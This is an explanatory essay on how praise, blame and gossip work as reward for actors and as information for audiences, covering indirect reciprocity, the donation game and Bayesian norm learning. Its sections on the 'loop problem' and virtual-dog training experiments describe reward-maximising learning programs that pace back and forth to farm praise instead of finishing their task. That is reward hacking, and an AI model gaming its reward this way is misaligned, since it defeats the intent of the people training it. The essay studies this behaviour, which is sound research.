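# Social judgement and reputation: how praise, blame and gossip reward good conduct and teach others what to copy

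## What a social judgement is and the two jobs it can do

People judge one another's conduct and express their judgements by praising, scolding, rating, recommending and gossiping. Psychologists and evolutionary theorists study this because it may help explain how people cooperate with unrelated strangers whom they may never meet again. More recently, computer scientists have begun to build such judgement into artificial agents.

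In a simple example, a few dozen families fish the same lake. One morning Marta throws her undersized fish back so that they can grow and breed, which leaves her with a lighter catch. Jonas, who moors next to her, tells her that she did well. That evening he mentions it to Ines, who fishes from the far shore and saw nothing.

Marta is the actor, the person whose conduct others judge. Jonas is the judge, which here means anyone who evaluates the actor's conduct and makes the evaluation known. Ines is the audience, who learns of the judgement without being its target. People constantly switch roles from one occasion to the next. If Ines repeats the story with approval, she becomes a judge too, and if her listener decides that Jonas is a busybody, Jonas becomes an actor. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides a simulated community in nearly the same way, into actor,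 witness and audience. "Judge" is a broader term than "witness", since people often judge acts they never saw.

Fishing the lake is also a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by being selfish but all do better if all cooperate. A family eats better this week if it keeps its small fish, but if every family does so, there will be few fish left to catch.

### Verdicts, sanctions, gossip, reputations and norms

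An evaluative judgement is an expressed verdict that an act or a person is good or bad. "Marta threw back eleven fish" is a neutral report, while "Marta did right by us" is a judgement. The distinction is not always clear, because listeners supply part of the meaning. On a lake where everyone already approves of throwing small fish back, the sentence about eleven fish works as praise, but a visitor might hear only that Marta had a poor morning. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021), participants themselves rated each message they had sent or received on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, with neutral in the middle.

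A sanction is a reward or penalty that someone gives in response to conduct. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) defines punishment, the negative kind, as a cost imposed on a target in response to an undesirable action. A word of blame can be both a judgement and a sanction if it stings. But a sanction can also be given without communicating a judgement, as in a game that Twardawski and Hilbig (2020), in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, asked schoolchildren to imagine. One player has ten piggy banks, each holding an unknown number of coins, and gives only two of the banks to another player. The child, who is watching, can then spend coins to reduce the first player's winnings, and each coin spent removes two. This penalty for unfairness is a sanction, but unless someone tells the first player about it, they won't know whether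 a low total came from the penalty or from empty piggy banks.

Gossip is information, usually evaluative, that one person passes on about someone who is absent. Dores Cruz and colleagues also count cases where the target is present but unaware of what the others are saying. Jonas's remark to Ines is therefore gossip, even if it is kind, but his compliment to Marta is not. James Greenslade-Yeats, a management researcher at Auckland University of Technology, points out that when two managers meet off the record to discuss an under-performing employee, their talk fits the traditional definitions of gossip, yet people view it quite differently from that of two junior employees complaining about their boss in a corridor.

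Work on artificial agents uses the word "gossip" in another sense. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, an agent gossips by broadcasting a message to the whole community, including the agent whose conduct is being judged. On the lake, the closest equivalent would be a notice pinned to the harbour wall. Marta can read a notice and feel proud or ashamed, whereas she may never hear about a quiet word to Ines.

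Reputation is the standing that results when people combine and remember their judgements of an actor. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* defines it more briefly as an attribute that partners ascribe to the actor, which makes clear that Marta's reputation exists in other people's minds and not in her own. By that definition, Jonas's private good opinion of her, formed in one morning and told to nobody, would count as a reputation. It is better to call that an impression, and to keep "reputation" for the view of Marta that Ines forms once she combines Jonas's remark with other things she has heard.

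Theorists need an explicit rule for combining judgements. The founding model of the subject, in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), gives every individual a single number, the image score, which goes up by one for each act of help and down by one for each refusal. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full list of ratings that an agent has received, and also describes versions that reduce the list to a plain average or one that gives recent ratings more weight. A fisher with two good ratings followed by a bad one has a lower score under the recency-weighted average than under the plain one.

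A norm is a shared pattern of approving some conduct and disapproving other conduct. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, looks for norms in three kinds of behaviour: compliance (doing what the group approves of), enforcement (reacting well to approved conduct and badly to forbidden conduct) and commentary (saying what people ought to do). In the older definition, from Sripada and Stich, a norm is a rule or principle that specifies which actions are required, permissible or forbidden. Heyes objects that this leaves it unclear what researchers are studying. A written rule is a sentence, but nobody knows what form an unwritten one takes in the mind, and a definition should not settle that before research begins.

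A social norm is something people approve of, not merely something they tend to do. If every boat on a lake is green, that is a norm only if the neighbours would grumble at a family that painted its boat red. If no one would care, it is just a habit. Evolutionary modellers use "social norm" more narrowly. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), for instance, uses it to mean an assessment rule, which determines which acts in which circumstances earn a good or a bad reputation, together with an action rule, which determines whom to help.

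### Reward for the actor, information for the audience

A social judgement is a reward when it changes what the actor expects or feels after acting, and information when it changes what the audience believes about the norm, the actor or the judge. "Reward" here includes negative reward, such as blame that hurts.

Jonas's compliment does the first job if Marta goes home pleased, or if she now expects him to help when her engine fails. (Researchers disagree about whether people welcome praise in itself or only as a sign of benefits to come.) His remark to Ines does the second job, and it can teach her several things at once. She may learn that people on this lake disapprove of keeping small fish, and that Marta will give something up for the others. She may also learn that Jonas worries about the stock or, if she knows that he owes Marta money, that he has reasons to flatter her. In Radkani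 and colleagues' model of punishment, an observer revises beliefs about how wrong the act was and about the punisher's motives together, and each revision depends on what the observer already thought about the other matter. Silence can also inform observers. If Jonas watches another fisher keep a bucket of small fish and says nothing, Ines might conclude that the practice is acceptable, or that Jonas is protecting a friend.

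Either job can happen without the other. If Jonas had praised Marta at the mooring and never mentioned it again, she would have had her reward, but nobody else would have learned anything. If he had spoken only to Ines, people on the far shore would have learned about Marta and the norm, but Marta's feelings and expectations would not have changed. The second case is common. Foster's *Research on Gossip* cites evidence that evaluations passed through a social network tend not to reach the people they are about.

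Twardawski and Hilbig turned the same separation into an experimental design. In the hidden condition of their game, neither the divider nor a bystander learns that the child has punished. In the private condition, only the divider finds out, so only the divider can learn a lesson from the penalty. In the public condition, only the bystander finds out. They match the three conditions, in order, to three motives for punishing: retribution, preventing the offender from repeating the offence, and preventing others from imitating it. The last two correspond closely to the two jobs.

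In everyday life, the two jobs are less separate. Ines, having heard about Marta, may lend her a spare net in the spring. Marta never heard the gossip, but it led Ines to help her, and if such things happen often enough she will come to expect them. She may also know that people on the lake talk, in which case the prospect of gossip affects her before anyone says anything. She is then rewarded by the general practice rather than by any particular remark. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, list three things that the option to gossip could do: make group members more concerned about their reputations, tell third parties how those members have behaved, and convey what the group finds acceptable. The first concerns the actor's expectations, so it is part of the reward job. The other two provide information, one about the actor and one about the norm.

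A social judgement can do either job without the judge intending it. Heyes argues that much enforcement is a very simple process in which unfamiliar behaviour makes onlookers uncomfortable and therefore less friendly. Their coldness makes the behaviour less pleasant to repeat, even though they have no thought of punishing anyone.

### The donation game

The lake is too complicated to reason about exactly, because fish stocks fluctuate and the benefit of Marta's restraint is spread thinly over every family. Theorists therefore mostly work with the donation game, which Nowak and Sigmund used in their model. Two players are chosen at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor may pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. If the donor refuses, both get nothing.

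Suppose giving takes *c* = 1 point from the donor and adds *b* = 5 points to the recipient's total. A donor who gives ends the round with −1, and one who refuses ends with 0. A purely selfish donor ignores the recipient's points and so refuses, whether the recipient is a saint or a cheat. Yet giving would have raised the pair's combined total from 0 to 4.

The dilemma is easier to see when both players decide at once whether to give to the other. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates this version with two people, each of whose blood contains a factor that the other lacks. With the same numbers, the payoffs to one of them are these:

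| | The other gives | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **I give** | 4 | −1 |
| **I refuse** | 5 | 0 |

Refusing earns one more point in either column. Two selfish players therefore both refuse and get 0 each, when they could have had 4 each.

A selfish donor will give only if the choice affects what happens to them after the round. If the same two people meet repeatedly, the recipient can return the favour, which is direct reciprocity. With strangers, the return has to come from someone else. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who are known to have helped others: A helps B, C learns of it, and C later helps A. C might instead use the news to decide whether to deal with A at all, which researchers call partner selection. In both cases C has to find out what A did, and can do so through other people's judgements and gossip.

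Suppose that giving today raises the donor's chance of receiving one act of help later by *p*. The expected gain is 5*p* and the cost is 1, so a patient but selfish donor gains on average by giving if *p* is above one in five. If news of the good deed never spreads, *p* is zero and the donor loses by giving, as in the single round.

In the game, everyone can tell what the good act is, and a donor can perform it simply by choosing to. Neither is true of most conduct that people praise. Some versions loosen the rules slightly. Lin and colleagues let the donor give any fraction of the full amount, so with the numbers above, a donor who gives half loses 0.5 and the recipient gains 2.5. The recipient then rates the donor, and future partners can see the rating.

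### Reward, policy and intrinsic reward

Nowak and Sigmund's players follow fixed strategies and do not learn, and strategies that earn more leave more offspring. Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, starts instead from a single program, the agent, that improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Nobody shows the agent the correct action, and it adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it collects over time.

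In the donation game, an agent receives −1 when it gives, 0 when it refuses, and 5 when another agent gives to it. An agent that meets only strangers who know nothing of its past should learn never to give, for the same reason as the selfish donor. The divider in the children's game could not recognise a hidden penalty as a punishment. But if the same penalty reliably followed the same act over thousands of rounds, a trial-and-error learner would move away from that act without having a concept of blame or representing why the penalty occurred.

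Designers can also add to the reward. An intrinsic reward is a term in the agent's learning signal that the environment itself does not pay out. Curiosity is a common example listed in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023): the agent earns a bonus for reaching states it has not seen before. *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* (2021) gives the usual formula,

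*r* = *r*ᵉ + *β r*ⁱ,

where *r*ᵉ is the environment's reward, *r*ⁱ is the intrinsic reward and the weight *β* sets how much the second counts. Suppose that a donor who gives always earns praise, and that the designer scores praise as *r*ⁱ = 1. Giving is then worth −1 + *β*. With *β* = 0.5 the agent still does better to refuse, and with *β* = 2 it does better to give, even in a single round with a stranger. The word has a different sense in psychology, where Sripada and Stich call people intrinsically motivated when they comply with a norm as an end in itself. An agent with a praise bonus is still pursuing reward, and its designer has merely changed what counts as reward.

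In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, each from the rewards it receives. Every agent is part of the others' environment, so that environment changes as they learn. A good reputation can also be worth having without the designer changing the payoffs, if other agents give more to those who have one. Lin and colleagues take this approach and add no intrinsic reward. Their ratings are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner has to work out whether a 1 is praise or blame from how others treat the agents they rate.

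## Judgement as reward to the actor

Suppose Jonas praises Marta for throwing back her undersized fish, and the next morning she does it again. She may have enjoyed the praise, or it may have led her to expect help, just as blame might have led her to expect people to avoid her. If she had been unsure whether fish of that size were worth saving, the praise may also have taught her that they were.

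The pleasure and the expected help both fit into the donation game, in which giving costs the donor 1 point and brings the recipient 5. If praise is worth *h* points to the donor, and giving raises the donor's chance of being helped once later by *p*, a selfish donor gains by giving when *h* + 5*p* is greater than 1. With *h* = 0.5, *p* only has to be above 0.1, compared with 0.2 without praise. The sum leaves out information because everyone in the game already knows which act is the good one. Outside the game, praise can also change people's choices by changing what they believe about the acts open to them, without changing any payoff. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) sorts explanations of why people obey norms in a similar way, using one reinforcement-learning framework to identify which variables in a person's decision a norm might alter.

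While Jonas is around, it is hard to tell which of these explains Marta's behaviour. It would be easier if she moved to a lake where nobody knew her or saw what she did with her catch. She would have no reason to keep throwing fish back if she had been doing it for the praise or the help, but she would continue if she had learned that it was right and cared about that.

### Approval as a reinforcer

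In psychology, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur, as when a rat gets food for pressing a lever. A punisher makes it less likely. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcers and punishers since early in human history, and that this is how people began to pass on norms. "Norm" here means only a regularity in behaviour, so a group without words for its norms can still have them, and can pass one on with just a grunt or an angry cry.

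The paper gives two reasons why evolution would favour people who respond to approval. One is that learning from experience can be dangerous and difficult. A child who tests a poisonous mushroom by eating it may die, and a farmer whose crop fails can't easily tell whether the seed, the soil, the weather or his technique was to blame. A scolding does less harm than poison, and the farmer can receive it while he is still planting. The other reason is that approval brings benefits. Early foragers who moved often could carry few possessions, so a good reputation may have been the most valuable thing they had.

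All this assumes that the person who approves wants the learner to do well. A rival might praise a farmer for planting badly. The paper uses Kim Sterelny's account of collective hunting, which he traces back as far as 1.8 million years, to show that the interests of approvers and learners could have been aligned early enough. Everyone who took part was present, so they could all see who took too much meat and had a reason to object. Parents therefore had a reason to scold greedy children before the other hunters did something worse.

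The paper suggests that a smile works as a reward because infants learn to value approval, whereas a common view is that people are born valuing it. A contented caregiver brings food, warmth and touch, while an upset one may bring loud and unpleasant noise. Infants learn these associations much as they learn that chocolate is nice and fire hurts, and they come to treat the caregiver's pleasure as good in itself. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement. If this is right, two of the ways in which praise could have influenced Marta are stages of one process, because approval first predicts rewards and later becomes rewarding itself.

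The paper presents this as a "how-possibly account" and does not test it. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) offers some indirect support, citing brain imaging evidence that people process material rewards and facial expressions in similar regions of the brain. The account less easily explains what happens when approval stops. A rat eventually stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food, which psychologists call extinction. By the same logic, a child who leaves mushrooms alone only because her parents scold her should try one when her parents are out.

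### Approval Reward

Another hypothesis, known as Approval Reward, holds that our liking for approval is innate, and it also addresses the problem of the absent parents. It treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function that counts pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. The function also includes a reward that is positive when someone we like or admire seems to feel good about us, and negative when they seem to feel bad about us.

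Imagining such a reaction produces a weaker version of the same reward. Marta, alone on her boat, can picture Jonas watching her and feel a little proud. If people do this thousands of times a day, as the hypothesis suggests, an absent judge can go on rewarding them for years. The hypothesis would also explain whose norms people follow. Thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, although the forty-year-olds control more of what they need. But nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that would produce this reward, and the main argument for the hypothesis is that it fits a lot of everyday behaviour.

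Approval more easily explains why people follow norms than why they enforce them. If people approve of honesty, then being honest earns approval, but it is less clear why scolding a liar should. Scolding earns approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the scolder values honesty, which requires them to have noticed already that people scold others for things they dislike. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for punishing, so something else would have to start enforcement, though approval could then keep it going. Sympathy for victims might have led people to punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

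Defenders of the hypothesis can reply by dividing the process into two steps. At first, people get angry with one another for reasons unrelated to approval. If one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi and their parents will buy only one of them, each sister stands in the other's way and may treat her as an enemy for the evening. People who see many such quarrels learn that anger at a person usually means dislike of what that person is doing. Anger then becomes a way to display one's values. Someone who wants to impress an honest friend can get angry at a liar, and someone who wants to impress a fashionable friend can sneer at unfashionable jeans. This is plausible, but it implies that approval alone could not have started enforcement, and it does not yet explain how a quarrel turns a friend into an enemy.

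### The loop problem

In both accounts, the actor tries to get more praise. Ho and colleagues argue that human praise mostly doesn't work this way, and that it would work badly if it did.

Suppose a dog has to walk three steps along a path to reach a house. Its owner gives it +1 for each step towards the house and 0 for each step back, and the game ends when it goes in. A dog that walks straight there earns 3. A dog that keeps stepping forward and back earns 1 every two moves, so it has 4 by the seventh move and its total keeps growing. A pure reward maximiser would therefore never go in. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle, meaning a series of moves that ends where it began with a net gain in reward.

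Most learning programs discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, for each move of delay. This stops the dog from pacing back and forth only if it discounts later rewards quite steeply. One step from the house, the dog can go in at once and earn 1, or it can step back for no reward, step forward again for *γ*, and then go in for *γ*². The detour is better whenever *γ* + *γ*² is greater than 1, which is true for any *γ* above about 0.62. If the detour is worth making once, it is worth making every time the dog returns to the same spot. With *γ* = 0.9, pacing for ever is worth about 4.7 at that point, compared with 1 for going in.

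The owner could fix this by giving the dog a penalty of 1 for each step back, so that a round trip brings no net reward, or by rewarding it only at the door. This is easy on a short path, but on a longer task with many possible wrong moves, the teacher has to work out a suitable penalty for each one and be watching when it happens.

A dog that treated praise as information would not have this problem. At each of the three positions, the owner might want it to go on or turn back, so there are eight possible lessons. If praise always means "that was the right move", praise for the first step rules out four of the eight, praise for the second rules out two more, and praise for the third leaves only one. The dog then knows the whole route and would learn nothing new by going back to hear "good dog" again.

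In practice, teachers make mistakes, so a learner of this kind should deal in probabilities. If *π* stands for a policy that the teacher may have in mind, Bayes' rule gives

P(*π* | feedback) ∝ P(*π*) × P(feedback | *π*).

The learner starts with a belief about what the teacher wants and gives more weight to the policies that best explain the feedback so far. If the two options at some position seem equally likely to be right at first, and the teacher gives wrong feedback one time in ten, a single word of praise makes the praised option nine times as likely as the other to be right.

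### Training virtual dogs

The loop makes it possible to test whether people mean praise as reinforcement or as communication. People who mean it as reinforcement should avoid creating loops, or at least remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, while people who mean it as communication have no reason to do either. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported the first experiments, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added several more.

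The task uses a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left and has to reach a house at the top right by going up the left side and along the top, staying out of the garden on the other four tiles. After each move, the participant, recruited online, gives feedback on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

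In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 separate moves, all made by different dogs. The researchers then checked whether each person's combined feedback contained a loop. Since a participant might think that one shock outweighs any number of treats, they also asked which combinations of feedback a dog would accept, for instance whether it would choose two scoldings and three praises over nothing. According to their own answers, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that a dog would choose over nothing. A six-move round trip, out along the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20.

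People might treat a biscuit as an incentive and a kind word as a message, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 other people. Half could use only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half could use only words. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in one group and 35 of the 40 in the other.

In the first experiment, 15 people praised correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. Neither account had predicted this. These people may have been trying to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later.

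To test whether people start with generous praise and withdraw it as the dog improves, so that the loop disappears in time, the researchers had 37 people train a single dog for eight game days. The participants believed they were teaching the dog, but its progress was scripted. On the last day, the dog walked the six-move loop and earned an average of +0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average was only +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although people were still rewarding the individual correct steps.

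In the final experiments, the dogs were programs that could learn. In each of three versions, 180 people each trained one of six programs for ten game days. Four of the programs maximised reward, and the other two inferred what the teacher wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the inferring programs to go into the house. Many reward maximisers paced up and down collecting praise, and their trainers did not cut back on it. In one version, trainers gave larger rewards to the programs that planned ahead, which are particularly good at exploiting them. All six programs could learn the task from a simulated teacher that punished wrong moves and gave a high reward for reaching the house. The results with human trainers were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

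This is good evidence that people design incentives poorly, but somewhat weaker evidence that they mean praise as a message. Ho and colleagues point out that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create loops by mistake, so a trainer could intend praise as an incentive and fail to see what is going wrong. The trainers' persistence in the final experiments makes this less likely, but they had only ten short sessions and nobody had told them how the dog learned. The experiments also tested only the people who give praise, and the researchers leave open whether real children and animals recognise it as a message.

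### After the praise stops

As evidence about learners, Ho and colleagues cite experiments on what children do once nobody is rewarding them. In one, Cooke and colleagues gave children stickers or praise in connection with a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children were still eating more of it than children who had only been exposed to it. In another, Rushton and Teachman used praise or scolding to teach boys aged 8 to 11 whether to donate their winnings to an anonymous child, and the effect was still there two weeks later.

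A simple reward maximiser should have stopped. Ho and colleagues suggest two things a child might have learned instead, using the example of a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. She may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, even if she cannot yet see how. Or she may adopt her father's liking for sharing and come to enjoy it for its own sake. If she shares to make friends and none appear, she will eventually give up, but if she enjoys sharing itself, she has no reason to stop.

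Neither experiment rules out the other accounts. The children may have come to like the vegetable's taste because the rewards got them to eat more of it, and the boys may have gone on imagining the experimenter's approval, as Approval Reward would predict.

The communication account has a clearer advantage when a child learns something about acts that nobody has praised or punished. Ho and colleagues imagine a toddler who climbs onto a chair to reach the kitchen counter, where he has seen a shiny knife. His mother scolds him while he is still on the chair. If he understands that she is objecting to his plan, he can work out that the counter and the knife are forbidden too. If he only associated the scolding with his surroundings, he might also avoid the knife, but it would be hard to explain why he does not avoid the refrigerator as well.

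This kind of learning depends on working out what another individual has in mind, so animals that are bad at this should seldom teach by reward and punishment, even though they learn very well from food and pain. Ho and colleagues find that such teaching is indeed rare. Macaque mothers, for instance, pucker their lips to encourage their infants to walk, but the encouraged infants walked significantly more than the others in only one of the twelve weeks observed. Cowbirds come closest to a clear case. When a female strokes her wing in response to a song, the male then sings that song more often. Ho and colleagues accept that such teaching may just be hard to observe in the wild.

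### Praise compared with what the learner already does

People praise a beginner for things they would not mention to an expert, so praise does not simply mean "correct". Learners can allow for this by reading feedback as a comment on how an act compares with their usual behaviour.

Suppose a dog is trying to reach a house, and a step forward is worth 8 and a step back is worth 4. If the dog chooses at random, it gets 6 on average. Relative to that average, a step forward deserves +2 and a step back deserves −2. Once the dog goes forward nine times out of ten, its average is 7.6, so a step forward deserves only +0.4 and a step back deserves −3.6. When it always goes forward, its average is 8 and a step forward deserves 0. In reinforcement learning, this difference between an act's value and the learner's average is called the act's advantage.

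On this reading, silence after a correct step means that the dog is doing as well as expected and has no reason to change. A program that simply maximises praise would treat the same silence as a loss. According to Ho and colleagues, this has been a real problem in training machines, because people often stop giving feedback once the machine has learned its task, and the machine then unlearns it. The closest comparison they offer is the game in which one child guides another to a hidden object by calling "warmer" or "cooler", where each call also gives the seeker information about the directions not taken.

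The virtual dogs' trainers behaved partly like this. They gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, but kept rewarding it even after seven perfect days. Strictly relative feedback would also have produced fewer loops. In the example above, the feedback for a step forward and a step back adds up to zero for the dog that moves at random, and to −3.2 for the dog that goes forward nine times out of ten. People seem to use praise both to mark an act as correct and to mark it as an improvement.

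The effect of praise and criticism also depends on whether people think the judge knows their ability. In experiments by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues describe, people took praise well and criticism badly when they thought the teacher did not know their ability. The pattern reversed when they thought the teacher did. This makes sense if people take praise for an easy task as a sign that the teacher expected little, and criticism as a sign that the teacher expected more, but it is difficult to explain if praise is simply pleasant.

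### Punishment that costs the offender nothing

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that participants expected harmless punishments that communicated a message to be as effective as harmful ones. Participants therefore did not treat punishment as simply an incentive, since a harmless penalty would then have no effect. *Punishment*, a conference abstract on the same question, reports that in some situations people systematically prefer a harmless punishment.

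These results concern what people expect of punishment, and offenders might respond less well to a harmless rebuke than observers predict. A harmless rebuke may also work because offenders take it as a sign that a harmful one could follow. But Ho and colleagues cite other studies in which people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that they understood the punishment as a message. This suggests that people who punish care about getting a message across, not only about making the offence unprofitable.

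The communication account is incomplete. Ho and colleagues conclude that praise and blame work as signals because praise is pleasant and blame is unpleasant to begin with. If the signals were arbitrary, a community could just as well use scolding to mean "correct" and smiles to mean "wrong", which they doubt would happen. Learning which act is right also doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. Marta may understand that Jonas wants the small fish back in the lake and still prefer to eat them. If she doesn't care about the fish stock, she must have some other reason to put them back, such as enjoying his good opinion or hoping for a tow when her engine fails.

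## Judgement as information for the audience

Jonas's praise of Marta depends on what she did, what people around the lake value, and how he judges. If Ines knows two of these, she can infer something about the third from the praise. If she trusts Jonas and knows that people here want small fish thrown back, she learns that Marta probably threw hers back. If she instead knows what Marta did but has just moved to the lake, she learns something about the norm. If she knows both the act and the norm, she learns whether Jonas judges fairly. Often, though, she is unsure about several of these at once, and a single verdict can mislead her.

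### Which feature of the act earned the praise

Even a newcomer who saw the whole act may not know what the judge liked about it. One stormy morning, Tomas rows out while everyone else stays ashore, and when he returns he gives half his catch to his neighbours. Jonas praises him. Ines, a newcomer who saw it all, can think of two explanations, that people here value sharing or that they value boldness, and she gives each a probability of 0.5. Tomas was both generous and bold, so the praise is equally likely under either explanation, and her probabilities don't change. They still wouldn't change if Jonas praised a hundred more people for doing exactly the same thing.

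A week later, Petra also rows out in a storm, but she keeps everything she catches. Jonas blames her. Suppose Ines thinks that he applies the norm correctly 90% of the time. If the norm is sharing, the chance that he would blame Petra is 0.9. If the norm is boldness, he should have praised her, so the chance of blame is only 0.1. Bayes' rule gives

P(sharing | blame) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

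Blaming Petra was informative because she was bold but did not share. Ines would have learned just as much from praise for someone who stayed ashore and shared last week's fish. A second verdict of either kind would raise the probability of "sharing" to about 0.99, if Jonas's mistakes are independent of one another.

This answer depends on which explanations Ines considers. Perhaps Tomas was modest about his catch and Petra boasted about hers. Modesty would then explain both verdicts as well as sharing does. If Ines had started out thinking sharing, modesty and boldness were equally likely, she would now give sharing and modesty a probability of about 0.47 each and boldness about 0.05. She would have largely ruled out boldness, but she still wouldn't know whether people value sharing or modesty.

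Ines may also doubt the judge. Suppose there is an even chance that Jonas has a grudge against Petra and would have blamed her whatever she did. The chance of blame is then 0.95 if the norm is sharing and 0.55 if it is boldness, so the probability that the norm is sharing rises only to 0.63, while the probability of a grudge rises from 0.5 to 0.67. To tell whether the blame reflects the norm or a grudge, Ines would need to hear what Jonas says about other people, or what other people say about Petra.

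Some evidence suggests that people learn norms in roughly this way. Heyes describes work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues, who combined Bayesian models with experiments. They showed that general-purpose reasoning could explain why people tend to read rules as being about acts rather than consequences, and why they assume that anything nobody has explicitly forbidden is allowed. Ines faces a similar problem, although her evidence is verdicts on particular people rather than stated rules.

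### Learning an act and choosing to perform it

In 1965, the psychologist Albert Bandura published an experiment on what children learn from seeing someone else rewarded or punished. The children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable Bobo doll. One group saw the adult rewarded for it, another saw the adult punished, and a third saw no consequences. The experimenters then left each child alone with the doll, without instructions. The children who had seen the adult punished copied the attacks less than those in the other two groups.

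The experimenters then offered each child treats and stickers for every act from the film that they could reproduce. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, virtually all the children could imitate the adult, whichever version they had seen. Seeing the adult punished had made children less willing to copy the attacks, but those children had learned them as well as the others had.

This was a problem for Miller and Dollard's 1941 theory of imitation, in which a child learns an act by copying it and being rewarded for it. The children in Bandura's study had learned the acts before they copied anything. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, concludes that reward gives people an incentive to display a behaviour but is not necessary for learning it. It also notes that the rewards and punishments in the film affected children who had received neither.

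The experiment suggests that public blame can also teach people how to misbehave. Anyone who hears in detail how a fisher cheated his neighbours, and how they punished him, learns a way to cheat. The story may deter listeners while they expect the same punishment, but they will still know the method if that expectation changes. Children in the group that saw no consequences readily copied the adult without having seen any praise, which fits Nichols's finding that people take the absence of a prohibition as permission.

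It is less clear what the children who saw the punishment believed. They may have concluded that hitting the doll was wrong, or only that adults punish it. The second test shows what the children remembered, but not which of these they believed, because the experimenter also signalled that the attacks were now acceptable by asking for them and rewarding them with stickers.

### Teaching by approval and disapproval

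The Spanish biologists Laureano Castro and Miguel Toro have argued for decades that approval and disapproval made human culture possible. They focus mainly on parents judging their own children. In *Hominid cultural transmission and the evolution of language*, Castro, Medina and Toro (2004) call an individual an "assessor" if it can imitate others and also approve or disapprove of what its offspring learn.

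In *The origins of normativity*, Castro and Toro (2023) describe how a parent watches a child do something and compares it with what the parent has learned to do in similar situations. The comparison produces a feeling of liking or dislike, which the parent shows. The child feels pleased or upset in turn and takes this feeling as a sign of how good the act itself is, so the child regards acts as good or bad according to whether the parent approves or disapproves of them.

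The child in this account learns from being scolded, but a brother who overhears could learn the same lesson. *Cultural transmission and social control of human behavior* (2010) extends the theory to approval and disapproval between unrelated people.

A child cannot learn what to avoid through imitation alone. A mother who never eats a certain berry also never does thousands of other things, so her child can't tell that the berry is dangerous until she scolds the child for picking one. Disapproval also makes copying more accurate, because a child who ties a knot badly has to try again. Approval can keep a child doing something that has no immediate benefit, such as staying quiet on a hunt.

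Castro, Castro-Nogueira and Toro (2024), in *Teaching and the origin of the normativity*, built these advantages into a simulation with 100 agents. They compared two strategies. Agents of both kinds copy their parents and others, sometimes improve on what they have copied, and drop any behaviour that does not seem to benefit them. The assessors also approve or disapprove of what their children do, if they have already worked out for themselves whether it is good or bad. There are four behaviours:

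| Behaviour | What an agent does without guidance | What an assessor parent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with obvious benefits | Keeps it | More accurate copying |
| Harmful, with obvious costs | Tries it, suffers and drops it | The child drops it without suffering |
| Good, with benefits that are hard to notice | Recognises its value 20% of the time and otherwise drops it | The child always keeps it, if the parent recognised its value |
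| Harmful, with costs that are hard to notice | Drops it, but recognises the harm only 20% of the time | The child drops it early, if the parent recognised the harm |

Copying gets harder as a behaviour becomes more complex. At the fifth level of complexity, an ordinary imitator copies its parent correctly 75% of the time, while the child of an assessor always does. If children learned only from their parents, ordinary imitators would preserve the full version of such a behaviour for four generations about 32% of the time. A good behaviour with hidden benefits would survive three generations less than 1% of the time, because each new generation would have a one in five chance of noticing that it was worth keeping.

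Castro and colleagues conclude that guidance about which behaviours to adopt or reject gives assessors an important part of their advantage, separate from the gain in accuracy. Their simulation shows that such teaching would be beneficial if it worked as they describe. But it assumes that children accept every verdict and that parents never mistake a harmful behaviour for a good one, so we can learn little from it about what happens when the judge is wrong.

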